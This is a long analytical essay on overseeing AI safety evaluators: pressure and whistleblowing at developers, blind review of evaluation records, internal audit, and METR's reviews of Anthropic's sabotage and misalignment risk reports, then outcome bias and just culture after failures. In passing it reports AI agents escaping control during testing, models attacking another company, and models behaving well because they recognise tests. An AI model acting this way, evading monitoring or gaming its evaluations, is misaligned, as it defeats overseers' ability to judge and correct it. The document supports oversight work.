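Safety evaluators at AI companies are in much the same position. They work for the manufacturer, face its deadlines and see their colleagues' frustration when they say no. They are probably easier to pressure in one respect, because a conclusion about Model X depends heavily on judgement, while an aviation engineer can point to detailed written standards. Boeing's staff also exercised legal authority from a regulator that could intervene, so a manager who pressured them was interfering with a government function. Putting the same pressure on Rivera may count as ordinary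 management.

AI developers could copy the survey at almost no cost. An outside firm could ask evaluators twice a year whether they have felt undue pressure and whether they would fear the consequences of reporting it, then send the results directly to the board. For a team of 20, the firm should report only totals, and a change in two or three people's answers would mean little. A result anywhere near Boeing's would still justify asking questions before the next launch.

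### A resignation and three dismissals at OpenAI

No published survey shows how common pressure on evaluators is at AI developers. The public evidence comes mostly from former employees. They are seldom typical and often have grievances, but they may be the only people free to talk.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care" needed as it sprinted from one launch to the next, and that it relied on releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards when problems emerged.

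Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes a passage from Robinson's essay saying that colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices. Robinson didn't accuse them of dishonesty. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes Robinson's explanation that the summer's mistakes were typical because of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". Robinson wanted the layered protection used in aviation and nuclear power, which keeps one person's error from causing a disaster. If this diagnosis is right, better pay for evaluators would solve only part of the problem, because even a well-paid and fearless evaluator will miss things with two days to test a model.

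OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Its pause over Astra in August supports the second claim. The reply doesn't really address Robinson's point about the care that goes into each launch, because a company that sometimes pauses can still neglect that care.

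The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* has since made a similar accusation in court. It alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, failed to comply with its own internal policies, and admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If the allegation about internal policies is true, some employees very likely knew, and either they didn't report the violations or their reports didn't fix the problem.

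The dismissals are harder to interpret. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

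A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

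Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about confidential material while doing something they considered part of their job. OpenAI has good reasons for such rules, since a leaked method for getting past a safeguard could help an attacker. It may also be unable to publish its evidence without revealing more confidential material. Outsiders can't settle the matter from what either side has released.

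The effect on other evaluators doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. Suppose an evaluator now believes that any warning, right or wrong, carries a 10% chance of dismissal, and that losing the job would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That adds 2 to the expected cost of a warning, so the evaluator gains by warning only when

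2p > (1 − p) + 2, or p > 100%.

An evaluator who was certain that a model was dangerous would still gain nothing by saying so. Even a justified dismissal can make evaluators afraid to speak up, if they don't know what conduct was prohibited.

A developer could list in advance what evaluators may share with each outside reviewer and name a person who must answer questions about borderline material within two days. It could also bar managers from dismissing an evaluator until Mei Tanaka, who chairs the board's safety committee, has seen the evidence and approved. Even if Tanaka agreed with the managers every time, the remaining evaluators would know that someone who wasn't responsible for launching a product had checked the evidence.

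### What the reporting rules protect

Anthropic has a policy specifically for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting the people who report them. In 2024 it committed to letting staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic released an updated reporting policy internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible breaches.

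The informal route is a useful addition, because evaluators are often unsure whether something counts as a breach and may not want to accuse anyone. The policy's main limit is that it is about noncompliance, and some serious mistakes, such as Sato's failure to test with photographs and Rivera's low token cap, may have broken no rule. A colleague who objected to either would be questioning a judgement, and could rely less on the policy.

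OpenAI published its equivalent, the Raising Concerns Policy, in 2024. Employees can use an anonymous hotline, and under the Preparedness Framework they can raise concerns about how the company is implementing the Framework as well as about violations. That seems to cover a complaint about weak elicitation. But OpenAI itself investigates the complaint and decides whether an employee has mishandled information, so an evaluator whose evidence consists of confidential test results has to trust the company on both.

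California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, gives some evaluators rights that their employer can't withdraw. Since January 2026, it has protected employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, for reporting certain information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

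Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. In court, an employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to their punishment. The developer then has to prove, by the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them even without the report.

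These rules cover some situations much better than others.

| Situation | Does SB 53 protect the person? |
|---|---|
| Rivera tells a manager that the company skipped a test promised in its published safety framework | Yes, since large developers must comply with their own frameworks |
| Ortega tells a manager that testing without photographs was a mistake | Only with reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
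| Sato gives test logs to an outside evaluator such as METR without permission | No, because private evaluators are not among the listed recipients |
| Nair describes the token cap on social media | No |
| A product engineer with no safety duties reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | No, and California's general whistleblower law mainly covers suspected breaches of the law |
| A contractor who rates the model's answers reports a missing safeguard | No, because the act covers only employees |

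The second row matters most for everyday evaluation. Ortega thinks there is a 20% chance that Model X crosses the threshold, and a court might or might not call that a specific and substantial danger. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% has a weaker claim, although the public would still want to hear from them if a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. A good evaluation team depends on people mentioning doubts before they have strong evidence, when the act is less useful to them.

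## Routine review of evaluators' records

In a routine review, reviewers re-examine a sample of evaluators' decision records on a fixed schedule, even if nobody has complained and nothing has gone wrong. This makes it normal for reviewers to ask evaluators about each other's work. An evaluator who would never report a colleague may still answer honestly when asked.

### A six-month cycle

Suppose the team that judged Model X makes 40 judgements in six months, and reviewers have time to examine the records of ten properly. Ruth Adler, the head of internal audit, should pick the ten, because evaluators would be tempted to pick their best work. Random picks are better at finding common faults than rare ones. If six of the 40 records have a serious flaw, ten random picks will include at least one of them 85% of the time. If only one record does, the chance of picking it is 25%.

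Adler could therefore deliberately choose five records where the model came close to a threshold, Daniel Osei overruled advice, or two people's probabilities were far apart. Hana Sato's biology judgement qualifies, because Luis Ortega's 20% was four times Sato's 5%. Tomás Rivera's cyber judgement doesn't, because 5% was well below the 20% threshold and nobody objected. It would be picked only if it were one of the five records drawn at random from the other 35, a one-in-seven chance. Reviewers can improve on that by asking a few quick questions about all 40 records, such as whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

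The sample should include models that the team wanted to hold back, so that reviewers can find false alarms as well as misses.

| Week | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth Adler | Picks ten records and collects the logs |
| 2 and 3 | Two reviewers for each record, neither of whom worked on it | Grade the evidence without seeing the conclusion |
| 4 and 5 | The same reviewers | Read the conclusion, interview staff and rerun some tests |
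| 6 | The same reviewers | Write up their findings |
| 7 and 8 | The people who made each judgement | Answer every finding in writing |
| 10 | The board's safety committee, under Mei Tanaka | Reads the disagreements that remain |

Reviewers' findings depend on their access. Reviewers who read only Rivera's written record would learn that Model X succeeded in 5% of attempts within 2 million tokens. Those who also read the logs could see that many attempts were still making progress when they reached the token cap. Reviewers with access to the model and a budget could run it to 50 million tokens and get a 30% success rate. At the roughly $10 per run that AISI reported, 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. Reviewers also need to talk to staff, since records seldom mention tests that someone proposed and then dropped for lack of time.

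Each reviewer should answer separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the evidence supports it. A reviewer may think that Sato was probably right about Model X but had not shown it. The evaluator can then correct factual errors in the review, and the file should keep the original version. If the reviewer and evaluator still disagree, with one at 5% and the other at 20%, the record should include both probabilities and the test that would settle the matter, rather than an average that neither of them believes.

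Rivera responds to findings about Rivera's conclusion, Ingrid Holm answers for anything the challenge missed, and Osei responds to any finding that might have changed the decision to release. Adler tracks which findings are still open but shouldn't respond to them on anyone's behalf.

A fixed cycle also means that review deadlines don't depend on launch dates. METR (2026) concluded in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company were more promising than reviews tied to the release of one model. A reviewer who has to finish two days before a launch is under the same pressure as the evaluators. Launch reviews also tend to miss faults that aren't specific to one model, such as a gap in monitoring.

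### Grading without knowing the answer

A reviewer who knows that Sato estimated a probability of 5%, and that the company released Model X months ago, will find it hard to give an estimate of 25%. For blind re-grading, Adler removes the conclusion, the probabilities and the dissent from the file and replaces the model's name with a code. Adler then asks two reviewers for their own probabilities.

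If the other two estimates are 12% and 15%, they are much closer to each other than to Sato's, so Sato probably read the evidence too favourably. If they are 2% and 20%, the evidence doesn't settle the question, and Sato should have written a range.

The method is better at detecting bias when it is applied to many records. If evaluators have no bias, they should come out below the blind reviewers about as often as above them. In 20 records, they would come out below in 16 or more only about 0.6% of the time. A result like that would be strong evidence that the team leans towards clearing models, and the developer would have it without waiting to see whether the team's judgements proved right. This is a great advantage for judgements about catastrophe, which events may never test.

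Evaluators may have a good reason for lower figures, though, because they have worked with the model for weeks and some of what they know never reaches the file. The reviewers should therefore see the original reasoning after committing to their own assessment, and say whether it changes their minds. If it does, the problem was an incomplete record rather than poor judgement.

Keeping reviewers blind is hard in a small company where everyone knows which models shipped. Adler can mix in models that the company held back, and old cases whose answers Adler knows and the reviewers don't. Adler can also use the old cases to test the reviewers, since someone who clears three models that later proved dangerous shouldn't be grading Sato.

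Blind re-grading mainly checks whether the recorded evidence supports the conclusion. If nobody tested Model X with photographs, the file contains no photograph results, and two blind reviewers may both overlook the gap. Finding missing evidence takes interviews and new tests.

### Four kinds of reviewer

A developer can draw its reviewers from several places, and each would probably catch different mistakes.

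| Reviewer | Best at | Main weakness | Would it catch Rivera's token cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second internal team | Redoing technical work with full access | Shares an employer, methods and friends with the first team | Probably, if it reruns the test |
| Internal audit | Checking whether anyone seriously challenged the judgement, and telling the board | Few auditors know much about AI | Only with a specialist's help |
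| External evaluator | Questioning what everyone inside takes for granted | Sees what the developer chooses to share | Yes, given the logs or the model |
| Procedural compliance reviewer | Checking that promised steps took place | Doesn't ask whether the conclusion was right | No, unless the policy required a longer run |

A second internal team is the quickest to set up and probably finds the most errors per week of work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, for example, tries to show how the company's alignment methods could fail. But such a team has no way to tell the board that managers are ignoring its findings unless someone gives it one.

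Internal audit, the third of the three lines, can report directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that directors need internal audit because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report of how large a risk is.

Schuett suggests that auditors could examine how an evaluation team decides which tests to run, and sit in on discussions of results to challenge biased readings. They could also try to predict later results from early ones, to help decision-makers judge how much weight the early ones deserve. Employees could bring concerns to the auditors too. Because the auditors work for the company but are independent of management, Ortega could show them confidential logs without sending anything outside the company.

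Schuett admits three limits to auditing. First, it can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and might have added weeks or months. Schuett considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the developer. Second, senior managers can capture the auditors, since they often find informal ways to influence people who are independent on paper. Third, the benefits depend on the individual auditors, because few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett would have developers train auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing.

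The auditors' lack of technical skill seems to be the most serious limit. An auditor who can't tell a sensible token budget from a careless one will confirm only that Rivera filled in the elicitation field. Adler needs a specialist, perhaps from outside the company, to review any record that depends on technical judgement.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) or the company's governance. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest as people find new ways past safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, while system audits fall in between. Auditors who tested only the model's behaviour would have had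 little chance of finding Anthropic's contractor gap, which was a failure of systems.

The company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining a head of audit on staff with outside specialists. The head of audit can then give each specialist only the secrets that the job requires.

The auditors could work continuously, quarterly, half-yearly, annually, or whenever a concern arises. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. An annual audit is frequent enough for governance, which changes slowly, but evaluation records change too quickly for one.

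The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors, because deeper access improves an audit but increases the risk of a leak. Adler could learn from policies and organisation charts that Holm was supposed to challenge Rivera, and from internal reports and interviews whether Holm did. Adler would need technical material, such as test logs, to see that the score was still rising. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting the risk of a leak with tiers of access, time limits and secure rooms that auditors can't copy material out of.

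All these reviewers can interfere with one another's work. Schuett warns that a board that receives many uncoordinated reports may suffer "assurance fatigue" while some risks go unexamined. Adler should keep one list of who has checked what.

### How reviewers treated Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has published more of this process than most developers. The first full exercise was its pilot sabotage report of October 2025, which concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. The stress-testing team and METR each reviewed the report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers and the stress-testing team's draft review, and let METR interview staff.

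Both reviewers accepted the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues report that the work led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially. It also supported training changes meant to make its AI models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The drafting team didn't accept every criticism and published without waiting for agreement. METR had read the internal team's draft, so the two reviews count for less than two independent opinions.

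METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, one from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. For the revised version, METR had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public text, another draft from the stress-testing team, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used its own tests of the model. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If Opus 4.6 behaved well because it knew it was in a test, Anthropic's assessment of its alignment was weaker than it looked. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version, and it described how its own two reviews differed.

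The May review was the least favourable so far. METR had more non-public material, including some left over from an earlier review, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research. In its updated review, METR objected, among other things, that survey answers are hard to calibrate and that Anthropic had neglected the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research but cannot yet fully automate it. Anthropic prepared changes, which METR also reviewed.

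METR recommended that readers use its original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Any developer should likewise keep the first review. After a good reviewer has had errors corrected, the final report reflects the work of both the evaluators and the reviewer, so nobody can tell from it how good the evaluators' own work was.

Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

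These two findings are compatible. The METR reviewers agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their main reason for agreeing will no longer hold as models become more capable, so a developer that records only the agreement will miss most of the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

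Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on the private report and extensive other data that Anthropic shared. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

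The private report also showed how much a public summary can leave out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but made the estimate sound well below two, and only a reviewer who had both versions could have noticed this.

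### What a clean procedural finding shows

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. The review does not cover substantive outcomes. A reviewer could check whether staff had a chance to comment on a risk report, whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approved it, and whether the board promptly received the comments.

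Such questions have clear answers on which two reviewers would rarely disagree. A clean finding is good evidence that nobody quietly skipped a step, which matters because people skip steps under pressure. It also gives employees reason to believe that the published policy is followed.

A procedural review doesn't show that any judgement was right. Rivera's developer could have run every promised test on Model X, compared the results with the threshold, invited comments and sent the decision upwards on time. The reviewer would find nothing wrong, even though Model X was over the threshold. The weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's argument in May also wouldn't have counted as procedural breaches. Failing a procedural review doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, since the breach may only have been a late email.

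The strictness of the review also depends on the policy. If a policy promises 50 million tokens per attempt, the reviewer can check whether the evaluators used that many, but a promise of "appropriate elicitation" is almost impossible to breach. When Anthropic has to decide whether a new model is "significantly more capable", a procedural reviewer can confirm that somebody decided but not that the decision was sensible. Companies that make vague promises will therefore tend to get cleaner reviews. A developer should publish the commitments the reviewer checked, so that readers can see how demanding they were.

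### Who counts as independent

Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on shares removes the clearest conflict of interest. The rule on operational dependence is harder to apply to evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices on its computers, because the access they need to be useful makes them partly dependent on the company.

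SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff, since an accountant normally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can end any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

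Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticize it is harder to reconcile with METR's reviews, which have twice publicly found Anthropic's case inadequate. Those reviews don't settle the question, because outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer without ties to Anthropic would have been harsher.

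Ties other than shares and fees also matter. For example, a reviewer who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be agreeable. Adler could ask every reviewer, including those on the second internal team, to declare close friendships, past collaborations and job applications, and could bar external reviewers from joining the company for a year after their review. The field is so small that a ban on all social ties would leave almost nobody qualified, so it would be more practical to pair a reviewer who knows the evaluators with one who doesn't, and to publish the declarations.

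### Levels of assurance

Readers need to know how much a review could have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of developers' safety and security, introduces four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). At the lowest level, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

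The levels describe how rigorous an audit is, and a high level doesn't mean that the developer is safe. An AAL-1 audit examines little, so it may miss many problems that a more rigorous audit of the same company could find. Labels like these would have helped readers of METR's reviews. On 20 October METR assessed a single document, and sixteen days later it published an assessment based on extensive internal data. Both reviews concerned the same report, so a hurried reader could easily give them equal weight. Even the November review relied on material that Anthropic had supplied, so it was still some way from an audit that could withstand deception.

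Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature. Companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that could be verified, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can spend months on the claim that "the risk is low" and still have nothing to check it against. This is a strong objection to audits meant to give a verdict on overall safety. It applies less to records like Sato's, where the claim is about a particular trial, so a developer can begin by auditing those.

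### What review costs

Secrecy limits what reviewers can tell everyone else. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms are clearly better than a right of veto. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

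Every reviewer who holds secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key to public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to get at internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Reviewers who can read the most dangerous material on the developer's computers, as METR's embedded staff can, don't have to store it on their own.

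Delay is the drawback that managers notice first. Bowman and colleagues chose completeness over speed in the pilot, and their report on the summer's risks appeared in late October. METR gave its verdict in November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered, which is slightly longer than the 110 days between major releases. Reviews this slow come too late to prevent a mistake in the current judgement, though they can improve the next one. A developer could have a second internal team spend three days reviewing the riskiest records before launch and leave the rest to the six-month cycle.

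Few people can do this work. Besides METR, Anthropic uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is talking to Hugging Face and others. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If every leading developer wanted six embedded evaluators as good as METR's, each would probably have to hire them from the others' safety teams.

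AI could help a limited number of reviewers cover more records. A model could check all 40 of the team's records overnight for missing fields, inconsistent ratings and scores that were still rising. In August Anthropic included a review by Claude, about two pages long, with the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well have found real weaknesses in the assessment, and Anthropic should answer any it found. But Claude's approval should count for little, because the assessment was about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

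Preparing for a review can uncover problems before the reviewer starts. Anthropic came across its January incident while gathering transcripts for METR. The earlier search that missed it had relied on an AI agent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The most awkward drawback is that an external reviewer needs the developer's permission to come back. If a harsh report might end the relationship, the reviewer has a reason to soften it, and may sincerely believe that keeping access does more good than one blunt paragraph. Developers can reduce this pressure through the contract. Tanaka's committee should sign it and be the only body that can end it early. It should run for at least two years and give the reviewer the right to announce that it has ended and why. Osei could still hinder a reviewer by answering questions slowly, so each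 review should state which requests the company refused and how long it took to answer the rest.

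## Reviewing a judgement after something has gone wrong

In a routine review, reviewers can grade a judgement without knowing how it turned out. After a failure, most people at the company know the outcome, and people who know a decision ended badly tend to think it was badly made.

### How a bad result distorts the review

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. Students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good result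 added 0.7 points to the rating.

Believing that outcomes shouldn't count did little to stop students from favouring decisions that turned out well. Of the eight asked about this afterwards, seven said they should have ignored the outcome, but those seven had still favoured the successes. The eighth was unsure. Four of the eight thought they had ignored outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

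Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description said, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Someone turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this choice 7.5 if the gambler won and −6.5 if the gambler lost. They also thought less of people who had refused a gamble that would have paid off. People may likewise think less of a developer that holds back a model if a competitor releases a comparable one without trouble.

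Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment online with 692 people and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

The severity of an outcome also affects how experts judge work in their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 practising anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw one version. Severity significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

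A swing that large could decide many cases. Suppose 65% of reviewers would approve of the care after a temporary injury and 34% after a permanent one. The chance that a majority of a three-person panel approves would fall from 72% to 27%, even though the anaesthetist did the same thing in both cases.

Results are sometimes fair evidence, though. Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably learn something from the outcome, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. A good decision record reduces the need to rely on the outcome but can't remove it, because an evaluator may have left something out.

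### Four steps for Model X

Suppose that in early August, five months after Tomás Rivera cleared Model X, an outside tester runs it with 50 million tokens per attempt. The model breaks into the simulated network 30% of the time, above the policy's 20% threshold. Daniel Osei, the chief executive, should strengthen the safeguards immediately, but the review of Rivera's judgement can take a few weeks.

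On the first day, before anyone writes an explanation, Ruth Adler, the head of internal audit, freezes the records. She copies the decision record, test logs, drafts and messages about the token cap, and keeps the exact version of the model and the test code. The people involved can read these copies but not change them. Outsiders may also demand that records be preserved. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

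**Reviewers grade the judgement blind.** Two reviewers who haven't heard the result grade Rivera's record with the usual rubric and give their own probability that Model X crosses the threshold. If a single record arrived outside the normal cycle, they would infer that something had gone wrong, so Adler mixes it with others, as in a routine review. She will probably need reviewers from outside the company, where fewer people have heard the news.

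Hospitals have a similar problem when doctors review each other's cases. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends asking reviewers specific questions about the care rather than the result. But a question such as "should the team have allowed more tokens?" would reveal the answer. Adler should first ask what might have raised the score and whether the team tried it.

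Two other reviewers, who know the result, could grade the same file. If they give it 3 points out of 12 and the blind pair gives it 7, hindsight probably explains much of the gap. A difference of one point could easily be ordinary disagreement.

**Adler then establishes what was knowable.** She lists the relevant facts with their dates, using only documents written before the release. She separates what Rivera knew, what others at the company knew, what an easy check would have revealed and what nobody could have found out. Rivera knew about the token cap, and either the logs or a few longer runs would have suggested that it was too low. AISI's report on larger token budgets came out in March 2026. If Rivera signed the record that month, Adler has to check which came first before anyone cites the report against Rivera.

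The blind reviewers learn about the 30% outcome only at this stage. They can use it to decide which other models need retesting and whether the threat model needs to change. They should keep their original grade of Rivera's work unless the outcome reveals that something is missing from the file, such as a longer run that somebody deleted.

### Sorting the causes

The same 30% could have come from six quite different failures.

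| Cause | What reviewers might find | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threat model | The team assumed that no attacker would pay for more than 2 million tokens | Whoever wrote the threat model, and Rivera for relying on it |
| Weak elicitation | The team expected well-funded attackers, but stopped testing while the score was still rising | Rivera, or the manager who refused more time |
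| Sound judgement, bad luck | The score had levelled off, and a technique invented in June made longer runs useful | Nobody, but Rivera must update the record |
| Warning overruled | Ingrid Holm, who challenged the judgement, asked for another week and Osei released the model anyway | Osei |
| Safeguard approved but not applied | Osei released Model X on condition that a filter blocked hacking requests, and nobody switched it on | The executive responsible for the product |
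| Evidence withheld | Researchers had seen Model X improve with longer runs but didn't tell Rivera | Whoever held the evidence, and managers if nobody had a duty to pass it on |

Reviewers can test each possible cause by asking whether fixing it alone would have prevented the mistake. For Model X, either a longer run by Rivera or a question from Holm about the rising score would probably have prevented the mistake, so weak elicitation and the lack of challenge were both causes. Reviewers would learn nothing more by working out whether Rivera was 60% or 70% to blame.

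Reviewers should require as much evidence for "bad luck" as for the other causes, because it is the most comfortable finding for everyone. If Rivera stated a probability, they should check it against the results of Rivera's other judgements.

An evaluation judgement can also be correct even though something went wrong, if a safeguard it relied on was not applied. The evaluators may have been right that Model X was acceptable with the filter on. But if the release plan required them to check the finished product, they share responsibility for not noticing that the filter was off. Similarly, somebody might have noticed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

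### Error, risky conduct and recklessness

Once the cause is known, the organisation still has to decide how to treat the person involved. Many airlines and hospitals use an approach called just culture. *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), by the psychologist James Reason, describes it as an atmosphere of trust in which people readily report safety problems but also know which conduct is unacceptable. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, popularised a version with three categories of conduct.

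| Conduct | How Rivera might have cleared Model X | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: an unintended slip | Rivera misread a graph and thought the score had levelled off | Support Rivera and make the graph harder to misread |
| At-risk behaviour: a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't recognise or wrongly thinks justified | Rivera used 2 million tokens because the team always had | Coach Rivera and remove the reason for the shortcut |
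| Recklessness: knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk | Rivera saw the score rising, understood what it meant and signed anyway to save the launch date | Discipline Rivera, possibly by dismissal |

The response depends on what Rivera knew and chose to do, so it would be the same whether an attacker had used Model X to shut down a hospital or nobody had ever discovered the mistake. The blind grades are therefore particularly useful, because the graders couldn't have been influenced by the harm.

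Reason also recommended a substitution test, in which the reviewer considers whether a similarly qualified colleague would probably have done the same thing in the same position. Adler could give the file and the original deadline to three evaluators from another team. If two of them also stop at 2 million tokens, disciplining Rivera is unlikely to prevent the next miss.

Critics object that just culture shields negligence. A company can describe almost any careless act as an honest mistake, and may want to if the employee is valuable or the fault is embarrassing. The substitution test could make this worse, since any bad habit seems to pass it if the habit is common enough. People harmed by a model would also reasonably expect a stronger response than coaching the employee.

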